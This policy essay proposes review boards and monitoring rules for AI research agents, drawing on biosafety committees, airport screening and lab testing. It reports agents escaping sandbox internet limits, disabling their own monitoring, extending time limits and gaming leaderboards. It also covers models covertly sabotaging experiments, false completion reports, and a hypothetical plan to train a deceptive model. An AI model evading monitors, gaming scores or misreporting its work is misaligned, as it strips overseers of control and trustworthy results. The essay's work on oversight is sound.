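### What fifty years of committees show

The oldest complaint is that committees differ too much. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that members with genetic engineering backgrounds dominated the committees and that 60% of committees reviewed only recombinant DNA research. In 2008 the ecologist Margaret Race gave a talk presenting survey data from hundreds of institutions. Its announcement, Stanford University's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), describes "serious ongoing problems" in following the NIH Guidelines and a need to improve or replace the system. The white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) still calls implementation fragmented, uneven and highly dependent on each institution's resources.

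Some of this variation is reasonable. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* (Johnson and Dobos, 2019) attributes "vast differences" among committees to the size, scope and needs of their institutions. A college with two small laboratories doesn't need the same committee as a large medical school. The NIH's response to the rest of the variation is to require common templates and a written assurance of compliance from every institution. That should make committees easier to compare, but two committees could fill in the same form and still reach opposite decisions.

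A committee's expertise is also uneven. In *A Cross-Sectional Survey of Biosafety Professionals Regarding Genetically Modified Insects*, 57% of 76 respondents were less confident about assessing modified insects than other modified organisms. Committees can call in consultants, as the draft policy encourages, but they first have to recognise that they need help, which is harder when a new kind of experiment looks like a familiar one.

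A more basic objection is that the institution that appoints the committee also benefits from the research it reviews. Members may be the applicant's colleagues, and the applicant may later review their work. The usual safeguards are outside members, public minutes and a rule that nobody takes part in approving their own project. The draft policy keeps all three, but it lets members with a conflict of interest count towards the quorum. On a five-member committee with a quorum of three, two members with conflicts could attend, step aside and leave the decision to one colleague.

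An institution can also formally accept the authority of a review committee that another organisation runs, as the NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* describe. This removes the problem of colleagues judging one another, but the outside committee may know less about the building and staff, and it may be lenient to avoid losing a client.

Committee review can delay an experiment by weeks. The University of New England's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* meets for 90 minutes a month and asks for submissions 14 days ahead, so a plan that just misses the deadline waits about six weeks for a meeting. Better figures are available for institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on people. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* examined 807 protocols at 15 committees. The median committee review took 57 days at the three slowest committees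 and 28.5 days at the other twelve. Meeting frequency affected review speed.

Putting studies in the wrong category also causes delay. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* found that studies without treatment, such as reviews of old medical records, took longer to approve than clinical trials. In 63% of these studies, the researchers had wrongly labelled the work a clinical trial. Delegated review is the NIH's main remedy for delays in biosafety review, and it should help if somebody checks each plan's category on the day it arrives.

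Biosafety professionals complain most about their lack of authority. ABSA International (2026), their professional association, asked the NIH for clear powers and funding comparable to those of the boards for human and animal research. In its surveys, several members wanted the same status as those boards, and one warned against administrators with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. Another wanted outside regulators to sign off before an institution could resume work after a major safety breach, so that managers couldn't overrule their own safety officer. These individual comments don't show how often approvals are rubber-stamped or safety officers are overruled.

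The NIH says it wants to strengthen the committees and align them with the other two kinds of board. It accepted ABSA International's case for delegated review, but not its suggestion that some low-risk work should only need to be registered. In the draft, the NIH promises guidance and recognises that institutions will need resources, but it does not commit to paying for staff.

### How far the model fits AI

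Under the draft policy, a biosafety committee can add precautions even after the NIH has approved an experiment, because it knows the local facilities and staff. Local expertise is just as useful in AI. A company's own engineers know which systems share a password and which evaluation everybody relies on, so an outside AI board would need somebody with that kind of knowledge.

Biosafety rules also classify organisms by risk group separately from the containment they require, which is described by biosafety levels. The same organism can require a higher or lower level depending on what researchers do with it. An AI board should likewise record what a model might do separately from the safeguards that would prevent it. Otherwise, "low risk" could mean either a harmless model or a dangerous one in a good sandbox, and the dangerous model would no longer be low risk if someone copied it out of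 the sandbox.

Under the draft, a committee assessing an organism that combines genetic material from several sources starts from the highest risk group among those sources, assumes that every sequence will work as it did originally, and then considers whether the combination could be riskier. Inherited risk tiers could work the same way, with a merged model starting in the tier of its riskiest source model.

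AI has no settled standard for containment. Biologists have a handbook that lists the equipment and practices for each biosafety level, so committees at different institutions mean much the same thing by BSL-3. In AI, "sandboxed" can describe anything from a computer with no network connection to a program that only instructs an agent to follow certain rules. An AI review board therefore has to examine each sandbox, and it can't assume that a design that contained last year's model will contain this year's.

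The number of proposals is an even bigger problem. If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform proposed one experiment a day, and only one in 10,000 belonged in Tier 3, the board would receive three plans a day. At half an hour per plan, a 90-minute meeting would cover three plans, or one day's worth. Agents also finish in hours what might take a biology laboratory months, so a month's wait is much longer relative to the length of an AI project.

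The NIH enforces its rules mainly through its power to withdraw grants from institutions that break them. This would work less well on AI companies, which pay for most of their own research. The July gain-of-function policy has the same weakness, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. Unless a law or contract requires a review board, a company that creates one can also abolish it.

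Biosafety rules also depend on having a person responsible for each experiment. The lead researcher trains the staff, reports accidents and supervises the work. Under the July policy, a false statement can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life-sciences funding. An AI research agent has no career or reputation to protect. Every Tier 3 plan should therefore have a human sponsor who answers the board's questions and takes responsibility for what happens.

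### Designing a board for AI experiments

A review board could sensibly start with seven voting members: two machine-learning researchers, a security engineer, the head of monitoring, a lawyer and two outsiders. Nobody has tested this design. Reviewer models can supply findings but shouldn't vote, since nobody can hold them responsible. The chair should report to the company's directors rather than to its head of research, whose projects the review board may have to refuse.

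At least one of the two outside members should know enough about machine learning to challenge the staff. Both need access to the actual files under a confidentiality agreement. They also need a fixed fee and a fixed term that the company can't cut short because it dislikes a vote. Smaller companies could share an outside board, as some biology institutions do, though rivals may be reluctant to show their plans to the same people.

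Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because employees often own shares in the company. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial interest could leave only the outside members. A narrower rule would exclude anyone who works on the project, manages it or needs its result. The outside members would then provide some protection against the financial interest that employees share. A quorum should be five members without a conflict, including one outsider and someone who understands the main risk. Approval should take at least four votes, so that a bare quorum can't approve a dangerous experiment by three votes to two.

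The board should meet weekly and accept plans until two working days before each meeting. One member can approve minor amendments between meetings and report them at the next one. If the list of plans keeps growing, the company should revise the tiers before it cuts the time spent on each plan.

A draft minutes template from the NIH (2026) is a good starting point for an AI board's records. It includes a summary of the research, the risks, the discussion, the conditions and the votes, without attributing remarks to individuals. It also calls for a formal way to verify conditions before work begins. An AI board should add the hash of the approved files and the name of the person who checked each condition. The company could publish a version of the minutes without security details, along with reports of serious incidents, including any experiment that ran without approval. Sharing near misses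 confidentially would also help companies learn about a weak sandbox before it fails them too.

Only the human sponsor should be able to appeal the board's decision, and only with new evidence or a claim that the board broke its own rules. Three people who took no part in the original vote should hear the appeal, at least two of them from outside the company. Executives may cancel an approved experiment but not start a refused one. If they could start refused experiments, the board would be only advisory, and executives would be most likely to overrule it when a deadline is close.

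Stopping a run should be easier than starting one. Any board member, or the person on monitoring duty, should be able to suspend a run immediately, and the launcher should block a restart until the board has met. Some of these stops will be mistakes, but if the training program saves its state regularly, a mistaken stop will lose a few hours of progress rather than the whole run.

### A voluntary alternative based on human research

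An informal proposal for an IRB-like policy would protect the AI systems in an experiment, in case they have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It also aims to make people trustworthy negotiating partners for future AI systems, for instance by barring researchers from offering a model a deal they don't intend to keep.

Under this proposal, reviewers would suggest ways to reduce harm, and approval need not be mandatory. A company might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, watch for signs of distress, and tell the model afterwards if researchers had deceived it. The reviewers could be a regulator, outside consultants or an in-house team. Two reasons to keep the policy voluntary are that nobody knows whether current models have any welfare to protect, and that compulsory paperwork could slow safety research. A model trained to deceive might also refuse the tests that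 would expose it.

Because possible harms to the model are so uncertain, advice is a reasonable starting point. Advice isn't enough for an experiment that could damage outside systems, since the people who want the result could ignore it. A board could handle both in the same review, offering suggestions about how an experiment treats the model and refusing approval only for danger to people and the systems they rely on.

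### Plan C before the board

In this hypothetical case, an alignment researcher sponsors Plan C, which would train a small open model to lie about its goals. The plan would normally belong in Tier 2, but the company sends every first attempt to train a harmful trait into a model to the board. One board member runs the lie-detection project, so that member answers questions and leaves before the discussion. Another is away, and the remaining five include both outside members.

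The board first asks why the company needs a new deceptive model. The sponsor replies that the team has tried two existing ones, but both lie about facts rather than their own goals. The lawyer asks what will depend on the result. If the detection method works, the company will use it to test production models before release, and if it fails, the team will drop it.

An outsider then asks whether the lying could spread to other subjects. The plan doesn't cover this, so the sponsor agrees to add a test. The model will answer 500 factual questions before training and at intervals during it, and the run will stop if the model starts giving false answers to many questions it used to get right. The test won't detect every side effect, but it gives the launcher a clear limit to enforce.

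The security engineer suggests a safeguard from biology. The NIH's minutes template gives the example of a virus that carries part of a toxin into mice. The toxin gene works only in cells with a particular enzyme, which should protect a worker who is accidentally exposed. Similarly, the agent could train the model to lie only when a prompt contains a password. That would make accidental use safer, but a mislabelled copy would be harder to recognise because it would seem honest in ordinary tests. The board decides that a lost label is the more likely accident and asks for a model that lies without a password.

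The training data needs attention too. Thousands of examples of convincing lies could damage another model if someone added them to its training set by mistake. One biosafety professional in ABSA International's surveys wanted live digital inventories so that laboratories couldn't hide "mystery agents", and the board adopts a version of that idea. It approves the plan by four votes to one, with these conditions:

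- The model runs without tools or network access, and only three named people can load it.
- The company lists the weights and training data in a register of hazardous files, and its production systems reject anything on the register.
- The security engineer tests both controls before the launcher accepts the job.
- The sponsor reports to the board after 30 days and deletes the weights after six months unless the board agrees to an extension.
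- The team may publish its findings but needs separate approval to release the weights or the training data.

The member who voted against thinks the team should first adapt one of the existing models, and the minutes record that reason.

If the sponsor had not known whether an existing model could answer the question, the board would have deferred the decision. It would have refused if an existing model clearly could, if nobody would take responsibility for the new model, or if the plan gave a deceptive model access to working systems. It would also have refused to approve a model as capable as those in production unless the company could keep the weights on separate, closely guarded machines. The company could also forbid some combinations entirely, as the July policy does for dangerous gain-of-function research. A highly capable deceptive model with open internet access would be a good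 one to forbid first.

Two weeks later, the agent requests two changes. The first is to repeat the run with three new random seeds, which one board member approves the same day because the risks are unchanged. The second is to switch to a model ten times larger. A larger model might lie more skilfully and could be more useful to anyone who stole it, so the sponsor has to submit the change to the full board as a new plan.

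## Monitoring a run after it has been approved

The board approved plan C on the prediction that the run would produce a small model that lies about its goals but is otherwise ordinary. The agent could, however, depart from the plan, for instance by adding new training data when progress stalls. It could also follow the plan and cause something nobody expected, which is why the board wanted the model to answer 500 factual questions during training. Even if the run goes as planned, the result could mislead, because a lie detector that scores well may only have learned the style of the training examples.

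Software can catch many departures from the approved plan by comparing the plan with what the agent does. It can catch a side effect only if somebody thought to test for it. Misleading results are the hardest to catch because the logs often look normal.

### What to watch and who may stop a run

The launcher, the sandbox and the network can record most warning signs without the agent's help. The table below proposes a response to each. A pause saves the run's state so it can continue later, while a stop ends the run and revokes its access. The thresholds are guesses to adjust with experience, since nobody seems to have published a test of rules like these.

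| What to watch | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time | Use passes 120% of the plan's estimate, or effort keeps growing without progress | Pause |
| Network calls | Three blocked requests, or one that gets through to an address not on the permitted list | Pause after the blocked requests, stop after the successful one |
| Files | The agent opens files the plan doesn't name, or writes to a shared folder | Pause |
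| New processes | A program starts that wasn't in the approved code, or outlives the job | Pause, and end the extra program |
| Evaluation code | Any edit, or any attempt to read hidden test data | Stop |
| Side effects | A measurement crosses a limit in the plan, such as plan C's limit on false answers | Stop |

Monitoring compute use can help with safety as well as cost. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the July attack. They were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Capping the effort per task and allowing agents to give up might have ended many of these attempts before the agents looked for help elsewhere.

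The agent must not be able to change the limits set on its run. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes an early research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Sensitive alarms also interrupt runs unnecessarily. An alarm that was wrong once in every 1,000 commands would interrupt a 10,000-command run about ten times, and the people answering it would soon stop looking closely. For a Tier 1 run in a closed sandbox, the monitor could reasonably log an unexpected file for someone to read later and pause the run automatically only for events involving the network or the evaluation code.

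After a pause, the run can resume if the cause was harmless and the files still match their approved hashes. The agent needs fresh approval for new data, wider access, more compute, a larger model or a different measure of success. Restarting identical code after a crash doesn't need approval, as long as the restart is logged and isn't used to get extra attempts.

As with the board's experiments, the person on monitoring duty, the monitoring software and anyone who sponsored or signed off on a run should be able to stop it, whatever its tier. Below Tier 3, somebody who doesn't need the result should confirm what caused the stop before the run restarts. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations also name the people who can revoke an agent's credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before others rely on it. They warn that a person who can pause a run but lacks the time or knowledge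 to use that power is mainly there to take the blame.

### Coverage, delay and escalation at OpenAI

OpenAI has had to explain several failures in public, so more is known about its monitoring than about most companies'. Before July 2026, it used models that read agents' reasoning to monitor many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. It did not use them to monitor the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents in those evaluations were practising hacking with reduced safeguards.

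OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because the company had already used the incident to improve what its monitors detect. Still, it suggests that the gap in coverage mattered more than any weakness in the monitors.

Poor escalation did as much harm. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or how much it mattered, so the repairs removed it only as a side effect. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting. A monitoring system needs a rule about who must be told about odd findings, including those people make by chance.

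OpenAI now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that uses tools. Serious alerts page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

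People see only a tiny part of what the monitors check. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding trajectories went to further review. Most coding is harmless, so this low rate isn't alarming in itself. But it means the automatic severity rating determines nearly everything a person sees, and a dangerous case with a low rating may never reach anyone.

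OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a similar system the company runs for its customers, warns that an action may finish before the monitor flags it and that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. A message that the system has registered a block doesn't prove that the work has stopped, so responders have to check that every process has ended and then list what the agent changed. Checks on irreversible actions have to happen before the agent acts.

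### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run was using a stored copy of the web to try to identify the author of a blog post. It was not meant to have live internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that several more direct attempts had failed first. A rule that paused runs after a few blocked requests might have stopped this one before the agent reached the internet.

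The monitor flagged the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That is a good response time. However, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

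The agent's run therefore continued for roughly 168 minutes after the breach, 150 of them after a person had started looking. Raising the alarm after one minute would have saved 14 minutes, while stopping the run by default when the alarm went off would have saved more than two and a half hours. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule less than four weeks earlier. Either the alert fell outside the most severe class or the rule didn't work under pressure, and the published accounts don't show which.

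The obvious remedy is to stop the run by default when an alert is raised. The reviewer would then have to justify restarting it, and that decision is safer to delay than whether to halt an expensive job. Even if the alarm is false, half an hour of idle hardware seems a small loss compared with an agent acting unchecked on the internet. Organisations should record the times of the alert, the review and the stop separately, because a single response time would have hidden the problem here.

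Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found similar cases, and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. In certain alerts, the monitors treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached outside the sandbox, although its requests had left it. Severity ratings should depend on what the agent did, so a breakout should still count as one when the agent gets no information from it.

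OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident, the company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools while it checked the repair. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, either of which should alone prevent the same kind of access.

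### Keeping the monitoring out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. The company doesn't yet know whether the agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. Developers can design approval gates before this is known, because in either case the agent should not have permission to change monitoring settings.

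The monitor should run under a separate account, and the launcher should attach it to every job without relying on the agent's code. If the monitor's signal disappears, the run should pause. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports that OpenAI is developing a system to ensure that all its workloads meet the monitoring requirements, which would help with forgotten monitors as well as disabled ones.

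Some agents are assigned to maintain monitoring software, so the rules can't bar every agent from working on it. Such an agent can write a change and test it on a private copy. A person should then install the change on the working system, after whatever review its tier requires.

### Runs that look successful

None of this helps much when an agent stays within its permissions and does bad research. In 2026, an alignment team had fleets of four to six Claude agents work on three of its own research problems and studied the logs. The agents submitted findings, a hidden test scored them, and a leaderboard showed which agents were ahead. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

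The first task was to teach a model sets of invented associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making it incoherent. Some of the agents cheated. One abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another gave up on the public test and tuned against the hidden one. A third decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky result. The hidden score still rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, an expert who knew what a good run looked like, thought the run had gone well. The researcher missed the cheating partly because it didn't spoil the run as a whole.

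The team found these episodes with what it calls check-ins. Software copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what it is working on. A judge model then scores the answer and the agent's behaviour, from 0 for an agent that is only trying to improve the measurement to 100 for one pursuing what the researcher wanted. An agent could lie at a check-in, and asking about its motives may change its answer. The submissions are stronger evidence, so a low score is best used to choose which submissions a person should read.

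The second task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, so firmly that further training would not remove it. The agents reached the top score almost at once, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. The team considers this the most successful of the three runs. A strict rule against departing from the plan would have prevented the extra work. It would be better to let agents add tests inside the sandbox, provided that they still report the original measure and a reviewer approves the new one before anyone relies on it. However, the agents' descriptions of their work became so full of private shorthand that the team struggled to tell what they were doing.

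The third task had no clear measure of success. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and model judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had realised that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. When the researchers intervened and asked for better science, the agents still prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. Asking them to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

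When the team repeated the task, the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed the entire run, even though the check-ins had found periods of real work. One agent, restarted with an empty memory, began collecting data from an online forum, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

Three runs are too few to show how common any of this is, and in Anthropic's August study later checks confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of trajectories. But noise on a leaderboard is easy to exploit. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will average about 3 points above the method's true score. Telling the agent which test decides its success may not prevent this. In one hobby project, a Claude model had been told that a third, hidden test would decide its success, and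 it still used its last 13 submissions to try different random seeds.

### Checks that a scientist would recognise

The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed tests agents on real analyses of fruit fly behaviour. One task was to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. An agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

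That sort of audit is slow. In another example from the same study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Few people would read that much to check an answer they could look up, and a research run leaves a far longer record.

Live checks can be much quicker if someone picks the right thing to look at. For a task about leg movements, the project's lead researcher plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the data went wrong before the agent started labelling it. Some errors don't show up in the plot. One common programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Each label then describes the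 wrong moment, but the plot still looks right.

The laboratory was testing agents and had no automatic monitoring of this kind. An approval gate could still apply the idea by requiring each plan to include one or two quick checks that a specialist would trust, along with the intermediate results those checks need. For the light experiment, a required file with one average per fly would have exposed the shortcut immediately. Monitoring software can confirm that the file exists and has a row for every fly.

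It is harder to decide how much of the method to dictate. Passi and Singh discuss this as steering, the work of guiding an agent before it starts. The laboratory's team worried that very detailed instructions would give the agent the solution, while sparse ones would leave it to guess. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. At an approval gate, the plan should specify the steps that make the result valid, such as averaging by fly, and leave the rest to the agent.

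An agent may also interfere on purpose. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company in which a model was helping with an experiment it might object to. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its runs and hid the interference in 11. The other 11 models hid interference in only one of their 220 runs, but several openly altered or blocked the experiment without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for a scenario in which models would misbehave, and Gemini said in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so these results are poor estimates of how often models interfere in real laboratories.

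In one of the hidden cases, the run finished normally and its logs looked fine, although it had not applied the approved treatment. The model reported this only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any changes. Those are good questions for every final report. But an organisation shouldn't depend on an honest answer, so the launcher should also record the hash of every input the program loads during the run, and withhold the result if any input differs from the approved version.

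### What a rerun or a second analysis can catch

All of these checks miss some errors because nobody can say clearly what a correct answer would look like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research has many questions like this. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but it takes judgement to decide whether an honesty test on a small model provides any evidence about a much larger one, and experts can share the same mistaken view.

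The paper gives several reasons why agents could make this worse even if none intends any harm. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers don't know to look for. Copies of one model share the same training, so many can be wrong in the same way at once.

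The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Today's models do make false claims. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, though people can usually catch such errors at present. In most sciences, later work would also eventually expose a bad result. The reply is that in alignment research, the mistake could come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

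Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds, chosen by the launcher, exposes a lucky result but not a bug, because the same code will produce the same error again. Catching a bug requires a new analysis of the raw data, done without seeing the first one and ideally by a person or a model from another family.

Even then, two analyses can agree for the wrong reason. In the fly experiment, a correct second analysis would have produced nearly the same number as the faulty one, and everyone would have felt reassured. Comparing the intermediate results would have revealed the error. Testing a new group of flies in which the chosen fly was less typical probably would have revealed it too.

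Adding more studies is less useful than it looks if they all rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't scheming, in other words secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose that the odds start out even and that each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is wrong and that they therefore tell us nothing. The chance of scheming is then

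0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly change it. A single study that tested the assumption could change it a great deal.

For plan C, the launcher could rerun the training with three new seeds, and a researcher from another team could recalculate the detector's accuracy from the raw answers. Trying the detector on a model that another group trained to lie would be a better test than either. None of these checks would show that the detector works on a large model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, which is the case the company cares about. Someone has to judge whether it would work on such a model before the detector becomes part of a release test. They should record that judgement as an assumption next to the result, so that anyone who later combines the evidence can see which other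 studies depend on it.

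## Testing whether the gate catches bad experiments

An organisation could set up all the reviews described so far and still not know whether they stop harmful plans, because the approval rate doesn't measure this. Suppose that agents submit 10,000 plans, 20 of them harmful, and the gate refuses 118, giving an approval rate of 98.8%. A gate that caught 18 of the harmful plans could have the same approval rate as one that refused 118 plans at random, which would most likely catch none.

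Auditing approved plans doesn't help much either when harmful ones are rare. If two harmful plans got through, an audit of 300 approved plans would have only about a 6% chance of including one of them. Adding known defects, called seeded flaws, to real plans and counting how many the gate misses is more informative.

### Apollo's proposed measures

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose measuring an end-to-end miss rate. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and measure the share that neither a model nor a person catches. This tests the whole system, which matters because even a good monitor may not be running everywhere. A monitor that catches 95% of the flaws in the activity it checks, but checks only 80% of all activity, catches 76% overall.

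Another measure, time-to-review-and-patch, has three parts: the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In OpenAI's September incident, the last part was by far the longest. Speed matters more for monitoring than for approval, because a plan awaiting approval hasn't run yet. A surge of alerts could make the delays much longer. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged trajectories a week, so at that pace 5,000 alerts would take nearly two years. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, and a drill with a few hundred seeded alerts would show how much faster.

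Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override, for decisions that a company reserves for people. This would be easier to interpret than the farm trial's 86% agreement with the agent, because the right decision on a flawed proposal is known. But someone who refused everything would score 100%, so the test should also include sound proposals.

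So far the published tests cover the monitoring models, not the people who read what they flag. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in real trajectories to test Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, and OpenAI's recall figures for Auto-review also cover only the model. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review or the repeated summarising that comes before it, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The summarising is worth testing separately, because reviewers can't catch a flaw that the summary leaves out.

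*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar experiment in which a model is told to sabotage research and the company counts how often its oversight catches the attempt. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the company would need a sandboxed copy of its research environment. An approval gate is easier to test because seeded plans can go into the real queue, as long as the launcher has a secret list of them and blocks them from starting. Testing the monitoring still requires the sandboxed copy, since the plans have to run. Neither test would show how often agents attempt sabotage without being told to.

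### Planted weapons at airports

One of the two precedents Pistillo and colleagues cite is airport security. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags, and screeners have to spot them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that airport managers review the results monthly and retrain screeners who fall below a target. The TSA may also replace pictures that nearly everyone spots with harder ones, and may check whether those that many people miss are unrealistically difficult.

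Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so the test images were off for an extended period, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results. According to GAO, the TSA concluded in 2017 that the images keep screeners vigilant but provide little information about what to teach them. Vigilance would also be valuable at an approval gate, where a signer might otherwise go months without seeing a harmful plan. But this effect means that the score measures detection while tests are running, and detection could fall if they stopped.

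The TSA also tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. The detection rates are secret, but GAO reports that the rates in tests run by local staff were probably too high. When a contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping their tests secret.

GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, published in 2019, shows how airport screeners could find out that a covert test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. In three successive six-month periods, headquarters teams found lower detection rates at checkpoints than local teams did, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the gap stayed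 within the limit. GAO's *Aviation Security* adds that the TSA later judged both teams' results too unreliable for national analysis and designed a new testing programme.

Pistillo and colleagues accept the objection that seeded tests probably overstate detection, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. A measured miss rate of 5% is best read as "at least 5%".

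Better secrecy can reduce the problem. The TSA's inspection office tells an airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word spreads. At an AI company, a small team outside research could send seeded plans to several signers within the same hour. Gossip can't reach a reviewer model in a new conversation, but the model may detect that a plan looks artificial. To check for this, the team can repair the flaws in some seeded plans, mix them with ordinary ones and test whether another model can tell them apart. If it can, the seeded plans have a recognisable style.

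Outside testers are worth having as well. An official from the Homeland Security inspector general's office, which is independent of the TSA, told Congress in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that all four of the office's covert tests since 2014 had found vulnerabilities. The TSA also began to judge airport directors partly on how closely their local results matched those of the headquarters teams, which rewards accurate testing instead of high scores.

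### Test samples in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories are tested with samples whose correct results only the testing programme knows. US federal regulations (eCFR) require the usual staff to test these samples alongside patients' samples, using the usual methods and the same number of repeats. Laboratories can't discuss their results with one another before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends a test sample elsewhere for analysis may lose its certificate for at least a year.

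Laboratory staff know which samples are tests, because the analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that they handled those samples normally. The tests therefore measure whether a laboratory can get the right answer, and are weaker evidence of how careful it is on an ordinary day. A gate could use both announced and hidden tests. If a signer catches 95% of flaws in an announced test but only 60% in a hidden one, more training probably won't help, though a lighter caseload might.

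The pass mark for bacteriology is 80%, and a laboratory that doesn't take part usually scores zero. A gate with 80% recall would miss four of the 20 harmful plans in the earlier example, so gates need a higher pass mark. The regulators' response to failure is a better model for gates. After a first failure, regulators can require training or technical help instead of imposing a penalty, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it can't show that it is correcting the problem. A laboratory whose certificate is suspended for failing must pass two tests in a row before regulators will consider reinstating the certificate.

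### How many alarms are real

With 90% recall, the gate in the example catches 18 of the 20 harmful plans and misses two. If it also flags 1% of the 9,980 harmless plans by mistake, that adds about 100 false alarms:

share of flags that are real = 18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

Examining all 118 flags is manageable, since it would take people about 89 hours at 45 minutes per flag. But the workload grows quickly with the false-alarm rate. Some of the stricter models in the code-review study described earlier rejected at least 41% of correct programs. At that rate, the gate would flag more than 4,000 harmless plans and only about one flag in 228 would be real, so few people would still be reading carefully when they reached a real one.

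Wrong refusals also slow research. If a stricter setting raises recall to 95% but increases false alarms from 1% to 3%, the gate catches one more harmful plan and delays about 200 more harmless ones. The stricter setting is better if missing one harmful plan is worse than delaying 200 harmless ones, which is likely in Tier 3 and doubtful in Tier 1.

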